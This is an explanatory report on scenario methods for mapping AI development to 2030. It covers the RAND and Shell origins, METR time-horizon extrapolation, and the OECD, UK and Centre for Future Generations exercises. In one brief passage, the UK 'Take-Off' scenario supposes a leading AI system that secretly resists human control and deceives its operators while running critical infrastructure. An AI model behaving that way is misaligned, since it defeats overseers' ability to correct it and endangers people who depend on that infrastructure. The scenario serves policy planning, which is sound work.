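# Scenario Methods for Mapping Possible Paths of AI Development

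## What AI scenario exercises do and how they differ from forecasts

An AI scenario exercise is a structured attempt to describe several ways artificial intelligence could develop up to a fixed year, often 2030. The organisers bring together experts in the technology, its economics or its politics to write or criticise the accounts, then look for what the accounts have in common. Governments, international bodies and research centres have run several of these exercises since 2023, mostly for officials who have to set policy before anyone can know how fast AI will develop.

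### Basic terms

A *scenario* is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, with its assumptions stated. It need not be a prediction, although some authors offer theirs as one. Specialists have long complained about the word. *Defining scenario* (2018), a futures-studies article, traces the complaint to a 1991 remark that few techniques in the field had caused so much confusion.

A *trajectory* is the course of AI capability within a scenario, whether it stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Two scenarios can share a trajectory and differ in nearly everything else. For example, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for UK policymakers, includes two scenarios in which AI progress slows. In "Slow Burn", few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Open Frontier", adoption is significant, many more workers lose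 their jobs to AI, and security measures are less effective.

A *frontier system* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems in existence, whether or not its developer has released it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at AI companies often start working with new models before the public can use them, so an outside expert may be describing systems that are no longer at the frontier.

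The *time horizon* of an AI system is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put the figure for the best systems at about 12 hours of software work in February 2026, at a success rate of around 50 per cent. Requiring 80 per cent instead would give a shorter horizon for the same system. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figure but cautions that it covers one kind of task and does not imply equal autonomy in others. Planners also use "time horizon" to mean the number of years a study looks ahead, so giving the study's "end year" instead avoids confusion.

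### Origins at RAND and Shell

Scenario planning started as defence work. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, date it to the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the 1960s, and most accounts credit the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, described the scenario as a context for defence decisions and contingency plans, and as the background for war games. An early text on the method, the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, recommends following a hypothetical sequence of events closely enough to find the points where a choice would change its course. Scenarios were criticised even then for losing touch with reality, and the text replies that analysts do not use them to predict.

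The oil company Shell turned the technique into a business method, as Wack (1985), the planner who led much of the work, describes in *Scenarios*. From 1965, Shell planned six years ahead by assuming that existing trends would continue. Long-range studies then convinced its planners that the oil market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers, which a system built on forecasts could not accommodate. In France, they tried combining two uncertainties to produce four scenarios: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether the government would liberalise its oil regime or keep it. Shell began testing scenario planning more widely in 1971 and recommended it throughout the group in 1973.

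Wack claims only that managers were ready for the possibility of the 1973 oil crisis; they did not know when it would come. He was judging his own method, but he is frank about its early failure. The first sets of scenarios simply combined the obvious uncertainties, and Shell's executives could not use them. Wack came to see these exploratory sets as a way to gain understanding, which planners could then use to build other scenarios fit for decisions. Planners made progress by separating what was still uncertain from what had in effect already happened. For example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges means high water downstream within days.

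### Three products that readers confuse

A *probability forecast* assigns a number to the chance that a defined event will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Changing only the wording of a question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. Forecasts can eventually be checked against events, and a forecaster with enough checked forecasts can show whether things given a 20 per cent chance happen about a fifth of the time. Sarma and colleagues find that almost no such record exists yet for advanced AI.

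A *set of exploratory scenarios* does not come with probabilities. The scenarios are chosen to differ from one another in instructive ways. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives diversity and plausibility as grounds for selecting its scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of its work. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, assigns no probabilities because the uncertainty is too great.

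Adding probabilities to the UK scenarios afterwards would be hard because they are not mutually exclusive. The real future could mix elements of several, or begin in one and pass into another, so their probabilities would not have to sum to 100 per cent. The five scenarios also leave out any policy response by the UK government, so that departments could test policies against them.

The third product is *one detailed narrative offered as a best guess*. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), tells a single story as concretely as possible and gives it two endings. Its stated aim is predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is a "scenario forecast", the future that seemed most likely to him and his co-authors, and that the real future would probably differ in many ways. He said that with unlimited time they would have written a range of scenarios.

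Readers can mistake the date in such a story for a median forecast, and they can overlook how each added detail lowers the story's probability. A note added in November 2025 to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* explained that 2027 had been its authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and not their median. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and no other year more than 10 per cent, may still think a later year more likely than not. Each added step makes the whole story less probable, though often more gripping. A story of ten steps, each 90 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only about a 35 per cent chance of coming true in full. The Hudson Institute text warned long ago that scenarios dramatise the possibilities they focus on and may do nothing for the rest.

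A detailed narrative can also be a recommendation rather than a prediction. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes in equal detail how the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, and its authors call this a recommendation. A reader has to find out whether a scenario is meant as a prediction or a recommendation before asking whether it is right.

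Even an exploratory set of scenarios involves some forecasting. In the slowest UK trajectory, progress slows, whereas Hobbs and colleagues also include a scenario in which it largely halts. Leaving out a halt is a judgement about likelihood, and the Government Office for Science states openly in its key findings that it expects AI capabilities to keep increasing. That forecast looks safe, but a reader who applies the label "not predictions" to the whole document will miss it.

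### Why AI invites the method

If experts disagreed only about dates, a survey would capture most of the dispute. They also disagree about mechanisms. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on AI research automation: the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. Toner and colleagues found participants repeatedly talking past each other because they held different models of how the process would go:

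- In the "explosion" model, AI takes over a growing share of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and human involvement falls towards zero.
- In the "fizzle" model the share grows too, but the research yields too little to keep capabilities compounding, and they level off early.
- A third model borrows Amdahl's law from computer science: speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less while other parts stay slow. Here AI writes the code and runs the experiments, and the work it cannot do sets the pace.
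- In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps calling for new kinds of human contribution, so people stay central even if research moves very fast.

New evidence may not settle disagreements about how fast AI will progress. Frontier models at the time of the workshop had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress would see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress would see a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem within a single organisation, where people with similar training read the same data and reach very different conclusions. The median date from such a group may not match anyone's actual view. Avin (2024) notes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that surveys show what people think but not why. A properly written scenario has to include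 those reasons.

Trying to force agreement has a poor record. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe a 2009 workshop where 13 specialists tried to draw a single roadmap to human-level AI. Participants tended to favour routes that matched their own research, and the group did not produce a roadmap. The organisers compared the task to climbing a mountain that has many routes to the top, where it is hard to tell which is easiest.

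The other difficulty is that past trends may not continue. Models have become predictably more capable as developers increased their size, their training data and the computing power used in training, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Since 2010, the computing power used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled each year. But Hobbs and colleagues stress that scaling laws describe past data, and that the theories behind them do not guarantee useful gains from further growth. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress to 2030. Based on evidence up to October 2025, the paper treats both a plateau near late-2025 capabilities and systems that broadly surpass humans as plausible by 2030, a range that a single central estimate would hide.

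The Government Office for Science goes further and separates risk, where one can calculate the odds, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of outcomes is unknown and more data will not help. That seems too strong for AI, because measurement can reduce some of the uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues argue that trends in computing power have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware. These trends are perhaps AI's closest equivalent to Wack's example of rain on the upper Ganges. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly extrapolate trends within their scenarios to make them concrete, but do not use the extrapolation to decide which future will occur.

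### Six exercises

The UK exercise of 2026 updates the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which the Government Office for Science developed in 2023. The Centre for Future Generations describes its five futures at length in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The CSET workshop didn't produce a set of scenarios, but it belongs with the others because its participants worked through the same kind of disagreement and asked what evidence might settle it.

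| Body | Date | Number of scenarios | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government Office for Science | Developed 2023, published April 2025 | Five | Help policymakers explore uncertainty and find resilient policies |
| UK Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Five, on three trajectories | Give departments a shared baseline for testing policy |
| OECD (Hobbs and colleagues) | February 2026 | Four | Set out the plausible range of AI progress to 2030 |
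| CSET (Toner and colleagues) | Workshop July 2025, report January 2026 | No set; four models of automation | Explore AI research automation and identify indicators |
| Centre for Future Generations (Özcan and colleagues) | July 2025 | Five | Inform policy decisions under deep uncertainty |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | April 2025 | One narrative with two endings | Predict as accurately as possible and provoke debate |

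### What users do with the results

The most common use of scenarios is to test a policy. Officials suppose each scenario in turn and ask where the policy would fail. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* applies this test and lists twenty policy options for Europe that, in its assessment, perform well in all five of the centre's scenarios. These options could still fail in a future that the scenarios don't cover.

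Contingency planning doesn't require agreement on how probable a scenario is. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for an attack if it is plausible and grave. Some organisations also rehearse their response. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) brings together 26 games at RAND in which participants faced severe economic disruption from advanced AI and worked out which capabilities and prepared plans they would have needed.

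Users also choose *indicators*, observable measures fixed in advance that show which scenario the world is moving towards. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and more than 50 per cent of AI research being substantially automated. If either happened, planners would have to revisit the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

A finance ministry cannot work out from scenarios alone how much to spend on each possibility. It also needs probabilities, preferably conditional ones, because knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does not show whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to work with scenario planners and estimate how the outlook changes under different choices.

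### The steps of an exercise

A full exercise runs roughly as follows.

1. The organisers fix the question, the end year and a scale for describing AI capability.
2. They identify the *critical uncertainties*, factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown, and reduce the many possible combinations to a handful of scenarios.
3. They choose the participants.
4. They run the workshop, and the authors write the scenarios.
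5. People who did not write a scenario, or who disagree with it, question its assumptions, steps and evidence. This is *cross-examination*, and it works best when it uncovers a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a participant's view of the larger dispute.
6. The organisers extract *common themes*: claims, mechanisms or events that recur in scenarios that otherwise differ.
7. They work out how far the results depend on *insiders*, participants with access to a company's unreleased systems or internal data, whose evidence the *outsiders* in the room could not inspect.
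8. They judge the finished set, and revise it as evidence comes in.

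## Setting the question, the time horizon and the capability scale

A scenario exercise needs a question narrow enough that experts who give different answers actually disagree. Before anyone writes a scenario, the organisers have to settle which decision the work will inform, when the scenarios end, and whether the scenarios describe what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, or how they change society. The organisers also need a scale for AI capability, and the available scales leave out a good deal.

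### The decision and the end year

Different decisions need different scenarios. A ministry planning electricity supply needs to know how much power AI will use. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that a single training run in 2030 could need about 6 gigawatts, at a time when all US data centres used about 20. For the ministry, that figure matters far more than how well the resulting system writes. For companies planning their workforce, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines AI advances with trends in talent.

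The OECD had the broader purpose of giving governments a baseline for many kinds of policy. The scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A department cannot act on such a general baseline until it adds its own assumptions about adoption, cost and law.

Most AI scenario exercises end in 2030, which is near enough for current trends to be informative. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* looks only 36 months ahead and projects capabilities instead of developing full scenarios. But an early end year can exclude the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. RAND (2025), in a paper with the Centre for Future Generations, put the plausible window for AGI between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

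Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected fairly slow progress to 2030 and human-level systems in later decades. They look like sceptics in an exercise that ends in 2030, though they may disagree with the optimists only about the date.

It helps to fix a month as well as a year. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, it nearly triples between June and December 2030.

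### Capability, deployment and social effects

Suppose one expert says AI will transform office work by 2030 and another says it will have little effect. The first may be thinking of what the best system could do in a test, and the second of how slowly large employers change their software. If asked about capability and adoption separately, they might give the same answers. A facilitator who records this as a dispute about AI progress will build two capability scenarios where one would do and miss the uncertainty about adoption.

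The OECD scenarios describe capability and treat adoption and politics mainly as possible causes of it. In the scenario where progress stalls, firms keep adopting existing systems, so the effects on jobs could keep growing for years after capability levels off. In the scenario where rapid progress continues, the public could still adopt AI slowly and grow less willing to accept it. According to the OECD (2025) summary of one of its meetings, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures planned to study how AI may evolve before discussing the effects on particular sectors. The Government Office for Science varies adoption and jobs alongside capability, which suits departments testing policies but makes it harder to see which part of a scenario an expert objects to.

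People who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about its effects. Hobbs and colleagues cite randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, where developers with AI assistants completed 26 per cent more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own areas of expertise were about 20 per cent slower with AI, though they believed it had sped them up. So a scenario author can't infer that programmers will get more done just because AI can write their code.

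A dispute from November 2026 involves some of the same confusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research work is much messier than benchmark tasks. He finds that the tasks AI can finish there are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's measurements predict, and that the gap is widening. But METR already cautions, in the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that most jobs are messier than its tests. Both sets of figures can be right, since they measure different work. Naam's criticism still holds against anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast of how much of a job AI will take over.

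### How the OECD built its scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, interviewed experts and applied standard foresight methods, including horizon scanning (searching systematically for early signs of change) and driver mapping (listing the forces that could speed up or slow down AI development). They then extrapolated measured trends to give each scenario some numbers.

The OECD paper uses evidence up to October 2025, four months before its publication. Because the cut-off is stated, readers can see which later evidence it leaves out. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's later estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the developer Anthropic.

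The paper has four classes of trajectory, each with a cause and a historical precedent:

- **Progress stalls.** Existing methods reach their limits soon after 2025 and nothing replaces them. Passenger aircraft got much faster between 1930 and 1960, then stayed at about 500 knots.
- **Progress slows.** Developers have already made the easy gains. Antibiotic discovery slowed in this way after the 1960s.
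- **Progress continues.** Larger training runs or new algorithms keep up the recent pace to 2030, much as computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades.
- **Progress accelerates.** Larger training runs, breakthroughs and AI's own contribution to research add to one another. DNA sequencing became cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020.

Hobbs and colleagues give reasons for and against each class. They argue against a stall by pointing out that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so some further innovation by 2030 is likely. They also note that acceleration might not happen, because a shortage of energy or of computing power for experiments could hold research back no matter how good AI becomes at programming.

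The classes were compared using the OECD's nine AI capability indicators. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly equal to human ability.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
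| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is a system's ability to monitor and correct its own reasoning. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and whole points are a coarse measure. For example, the slowing and continuing scenarios have the same scores for language and social interaction, although their descriptions differ a good deal. The stalled scenario, meant to resemble 2025, has the same scores that the OECD gave to systems of late 2024, so either no ability rose by a full point in the meantime or nobody rescored the systems.

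The main scenarios assume that different abilities keep improving at their current relative rates. Each class also has two variants that drop this assumption:

- If progress stalls, AI could still become a better narrow problem solver, or a competent agent for simple computer tasks.
- If it slows, AI could gain simple robotic skills, or remain socially limited.
- If it continues, "Forgetful AI" has a weak memory that also holds back its problem solving and social skills, while "Digital-Only AI" makes little headway in the physical world.
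- If it accelerates, AI could reach 5 on every indicator, which the paper treats as one version of AGI, or go beyond 5 on most of them and become superintelligent.

A labour ministry might care more about some of these variants than about the difference between two neighbouring classes. The eight variants also don't cover every possibility. Hobbs and colleagues note, for example, that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

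### What the interviewed experts expected

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine technical experts in computer science or robotics. Eight work at universities: Álvaro Soto in Chile, Friedrik Heintz in Sweden, Gopal Ramchurn and Nick Jennings in England, Susan Leavy in Ireland, Hiroshi Ishiguro in Japan, Stuart Russell in California and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. The ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the UK's AI Security Institute. None is from an AI company. The OECD's expert group then reviewed the proposed scenarios.

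The interviewers asked what AI systems would reliably achieve by 2030, what the best of them would still be unable to do, how much human involvement they would need, and what evidence pointed either way. The question about what AI will still be unable to do is worth copying because both enthusiasts and sceptics have to answer it concretely.

The experts expected the fastest progress in mathematics, programming and other well-defined reasoning, and in agents that carry out digital tasks. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity, long-range planning and open-ended social tasks. They disagreed about whether success at exam-style problems would extend to planning in complex, changing environments. Some hoped that more reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results during training, would improve creativity, while others thought that current designs impose a basic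 limit on it. The experts also pointed out that how much a system relies on people is partly a design choice, so the answer to a question about capability can depend on deployment.

Hobbs and colleagues declined to assign probabilities to the scenarios, but the performance their experts expected in 2030 matched the slowing and continuing classes. A reader who treats the four classes as equally likely is therefore departing from what the experts expected. All the experts still thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. For some, the range included superintelligence by 2030, and some thought a halt plausible. Others doubted that AI would match humans even over decades. The paper attributes most views to "some" experts, so readers can't tell, for example, how many thought a halt plausible. Reporting how many experts held each view would have fixed this without assigning probabilities.

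### Extrapolating a time horizon

The software figures in the OECD scenarios start from the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, in which Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the 50 per cent horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Hobbs and colleagues kept that rate in the continuing scenario. In the slowing scenario, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last, and in the accelerating scenario, each takes 10 per cent less time. In the stalled scenario, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing.

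A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) over *m* months. An exercise that runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 covers 48 months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 48 months | Growth | A one-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 16 times | 16 hours, or two working days |
| 7 months | 6.9 | 116 times | 116 hours, or about three working weeks |
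| 4 months | 12 | 4,096 times | 4,096 hours, or about two working years |

All three rows start from the same system. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with more tasks, and its results depend heavily on the period chosen. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over 48 months, these rates give growth of about 175, 2,300 and 90,000 times. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half, and this rounding explains most of the gap between 116 and 175. At the 89-day rate, one hour would grow to more than forty years of full-time work. That rate is based on about two years of models, and METR published no confidence interval for it.

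Assumptions about acceleration matter just as much. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10 per cent figure relatively arbitrary. The accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 per cent faster than the last, in 2034 at 3 per cent, and in 2037 with no acceleration. The 10 per cent curve also cannot continue indefinitely, because doubling times that start at seven months and keep shrinking by a tenth add up to only 70 months, at which point the horizon would be infinite.

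The units in the OECD figures are easy to misread. In the continuing scenario, AI systems complete software tasks of up to 24 days half the time. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so these are 24-hour days, and 24 of them come to 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work. Most managers would take 24 days to mean about five weeks.

The paper also gives two figures for the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. The scenarios appear to use 137, since doubling it gives the stalled scenario's horizon of a little over four hours. For science questions, the horizon is more than a month in the slowing scenario but only one month in the continuing scenario, which must be a mistake.

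### What the scale hides

METR has warned since May 2026 that its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, introduced that January, give unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The OECD's 576 hours is 36 times that limit, so those tasks could not show whether the continuing scenario had come true. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning few of its tasks were still too hard for the best models. The times humans need for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

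METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

New tasks can change a model's estimated horizon even when the model stays the same. In METR's January revision, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, which made the trend steeper.

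Equal multiples on the scale may not be equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons in earlier years may reflect models passing through this range.

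Software tasks are a poor stand-in for general ability, but researchers use them because the data on them is best and a program can check the answers. In the OECD's table, AI systems had a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes for software but only 1.8 minutes for operating a computer by sight. The horizon for autonomous driving was doubling every 20 months, while the horizon for mathematics was doubling in less than three months. Work that needs judgement is even harder to place on the scale. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful.

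The success rate also changes what a horizon means. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes at 50 per cent and 26 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a *b* of about 0.83. At 99 per cent the same curve gives roughly half a minute. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

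At a 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users can rely on the system for the first group if they can tell in advance which tasks belong to it. Otherwise, they must check everything. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that horizons at 80 per cent are five to ten times shorter than at 50 per cent. At the higher rate, their 576-hour figure would fall to between 58 and 115 hours, or roughly one and a half to three working weeks. Participants in an exercise therefore need a question that specifies the kind of task and the success rate, such as whether AI will complete a 40-hour software project four times out of five by December 2030.

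## Turning uncertainties into a small set of scenarios

After fixing the question, the end year and the capability scale, the organisers still face far more possible futures than anyone could write up. In 2023 the UK government started with 27 uncertain factors, which would produce more than 134 million combinations even if each could turn out in only two ways. It ended with five scenarios, and published enough of its working for others to copy the method and see where it can go wrong.

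### How the UK narrowed 27 factors to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) combines expert workshops with *morphological analysis*, which means listing every combination of outcomes for several uncertainties and removing the combinations whose outcomes contradict each other. The process had six steps.

1. Choose the critical uncertainties. Desk research and workshops produced the 27 factors, which the team grouped into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context. Developments that looked fairly certain, such as more capable models over the next few years, became background to every scenario.
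2. Define the extremes. The team turned each uncertainty into an axis with two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually and only responds to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of AGI sets its own goals and improves itself.
3. Combine them. Five axes with two ends each give 2^5, or 32, combinations.
4. Remove the incoherent ones. The team tested each outcome against every other and struck out combinations that were particularly implausible or contradictory. Thirteen remained.
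5. Vote. Experts voted on the 13 to help find five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".
6. Write. The authors turned each of the five into a full narrative and put back the detail that the axes had left out.

The team called its two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification". Each end also combines several claims. At the "higher use" end, for example, AI is part of many daily routines, and government and businesses consult the public, which helps to make people feel positive about AI. A future where everyone uses AI and many people resent it fits neither end. Yet one of the final scenarios, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", has widespread business use and a strong public backlash, so the team must have separated use from public attitudes when writing the scenarios. Combinations removed at step 4 can't be adjusted this way because they never reach the writing stage.

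### The arithmetic of removing combinations

Checking pairs of outcomes saves work, because contradictions usually involve two outcomes rather than all five. Five axes form ten pairs, each with four combinations of outcomes, so the team needs 40 checks.

Each forbidden pair removes a quarter of the combinations, 8 of 32, because it fixes two axes and leaves three free (2^3 = 8). Two forbidden pairs on four different axes remove 14 and leave 18, because 2 combinations contain both pairs and should count only once. If the two pairs use opposite ends of the same axis, no combination contains both, so they remove 16, half of the total.

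The Government Office for Science's methodology chapter says that 32 combinations of the five axes were reduced to 13, but it doesn't list the pairs it rejected. Rejecting just four pairs could be enough. For example, if the axes are placed in a row and the high ends of neighbouring axes can't occur together, exactly 13 combinations remain. Without the list, readers can't tell whether the 19 exclusions depend on four judgements or dozens. Anyone copying the method should publish the list, which would take half a page.

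### The 2026 version and the distance between its scenarios

For 2026, the Government Office for Science used six axes, with labour displacement now an axis of its own, and scored each from 1 to 5. The ends of each scale are relative to what seems plausible in 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. High scores can be bad, since a 5 on displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers.

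Six five-point axes give 5^6, or 15,625, combinations and require 375 pairwise checks. At two minutes a check, these would take twelve and a half hours, compared with 80 minutes for the 40 checks in the earlier version. Forbidding one pair of scores also removes a smaller share of the combinations than before, only 625, or 4 per cent. Forbidding ranges of scores is more efficient. For example, ruling out a capability score of 1 or 2 alongside a displacement score of 4 or 5 would remove 2,500 combinations at once.

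The office says its method is unchanged, but it reports a count of combinations and a vote only for the original set of scenarios. It rewrote the scenarios in 2026 using the new axes, workshops and peer review, so it seems to have used the scores more to describe the scenarios than to filter them.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
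|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies dominate the market and AI displaces a large share of office workers. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

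A simple way to measure the distance between two scenarios is to add up the differences between their scores on each axis. For Slow Burn and Take-Off, in the table's order, this gives 4 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 17, out of a possible 24. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are only 8 apart, the smallest distance in the set, even though they belong to different capability trajectories. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but are 10 apart. A department that picks one scenario from each trajectory to save time may end up with two that are similar in most other respects.

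The five UK scenarios are 11.6 apart on average across all ten pairs. Two combinations drawn at random would average 9.6, and the most widely spread set of five would average 14.4. The UK set is therefore more varied than a random set would typically be, but its scenarios are not all at the extremes.

These sums treat every axis as equally important and every step as the same size. Three of the 8 points between Transformation Economy and Take-Off come from security. Systems generally do as intended in the first scenario, while in the second a system deceives its operators while running critical infrastructure, a difference few officials would consider small. Users can give more weight to the axes that matter for their decision and recalculate the distances.

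### Two headline variables with other factors underneath

The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis, narrowing 25 factors to nine. Each factor had to matter to policy decisions and be as causally independent of the others as possible. The centre dropped public backlash because it works mainly through other factors, such as the chance of an international agreement. It dropped job losses because they follow largely from how autonomous AI systems become. The UK, by contrast, made job losses an axis. Varying a factor that mostly follows from another adds few new scenarios, but a labour ministry may still need scenarios with different levels of job losses.

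All nine factors are yes-or-no questions, most with a threshold that an observer could check later. "Automated AI R&D", for instance, means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. Nine such questions give 512 combinations. The centre then removed pairs and triplets of answers, using four rules:

- The United States and China do not enter an escalating AI race unless AI research is automated.
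- If AI research is not automated, the set leaves out futures without a reliable method of keeping very advanced AI to its developer's goals, because the problem is less pressing there.
- No developer is at least a year ahead of all others while the US lead over China is narrow, unless a multilateral agreement exists.
- Powerful models that anyone can download always lead to large-scale misuse. The centre considered the alternative plausible but less useful to policymakers.

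Applied literally, these rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The centre grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures by discussing which differences would matter to a decision-maker, so most of the narrowing came from judgement about relevance rather than logic.

The second rule also removes futures with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment, even though that described the world when the centre did its work. It keeps futures where someone has solved alignment without automated research. When a factor stops mattering, merging the scenarios that differ only in that factor is safer than deleting one of them.

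Readers of the finished scenarios see much less of this process. The Centre for Future Generations presents its scenarios using two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. Shell's planners in France had used a two-by-two grid of this kind, which on its own gives four scenarios. The centre has five, each with two endings.

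In "Plateau", a leading company gambles on one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending the run disappoints, investors leave, and people carry on using cheap, modest AI. In the other it succeeds. A rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, a research collective removes its safeguards, and automated hacking spreads. The two endings share everything up to the training run, so a reader can see which event separates them. Some branches came from reviewers. The centre had assumed an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but experts described a lasting standoff instead. It then wrote both.

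This format suits busy readers who need a few memorable futures and want to know where those futures diverge. It is less useful for testing policies, because a user who wants to change one of the other factors has to look it up in the methodology.

### Scoring how each outcome affects the others

A pairwise check gives a yes or a no, but many influences are matters of degree. *Cross-impact balance* replaces the yes or no with a score. Experts take each outcome of each factor and judge how strongly it promotes or hinders every outcome of the other factors, from −3 to +3. For any complete scenario, they then add up the influences on each possible outcome:

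balance of an outcome = sum of the scores it receives from the outcomes chosen for all the other factors

A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the outcome with the highest balance, or tied for highest.

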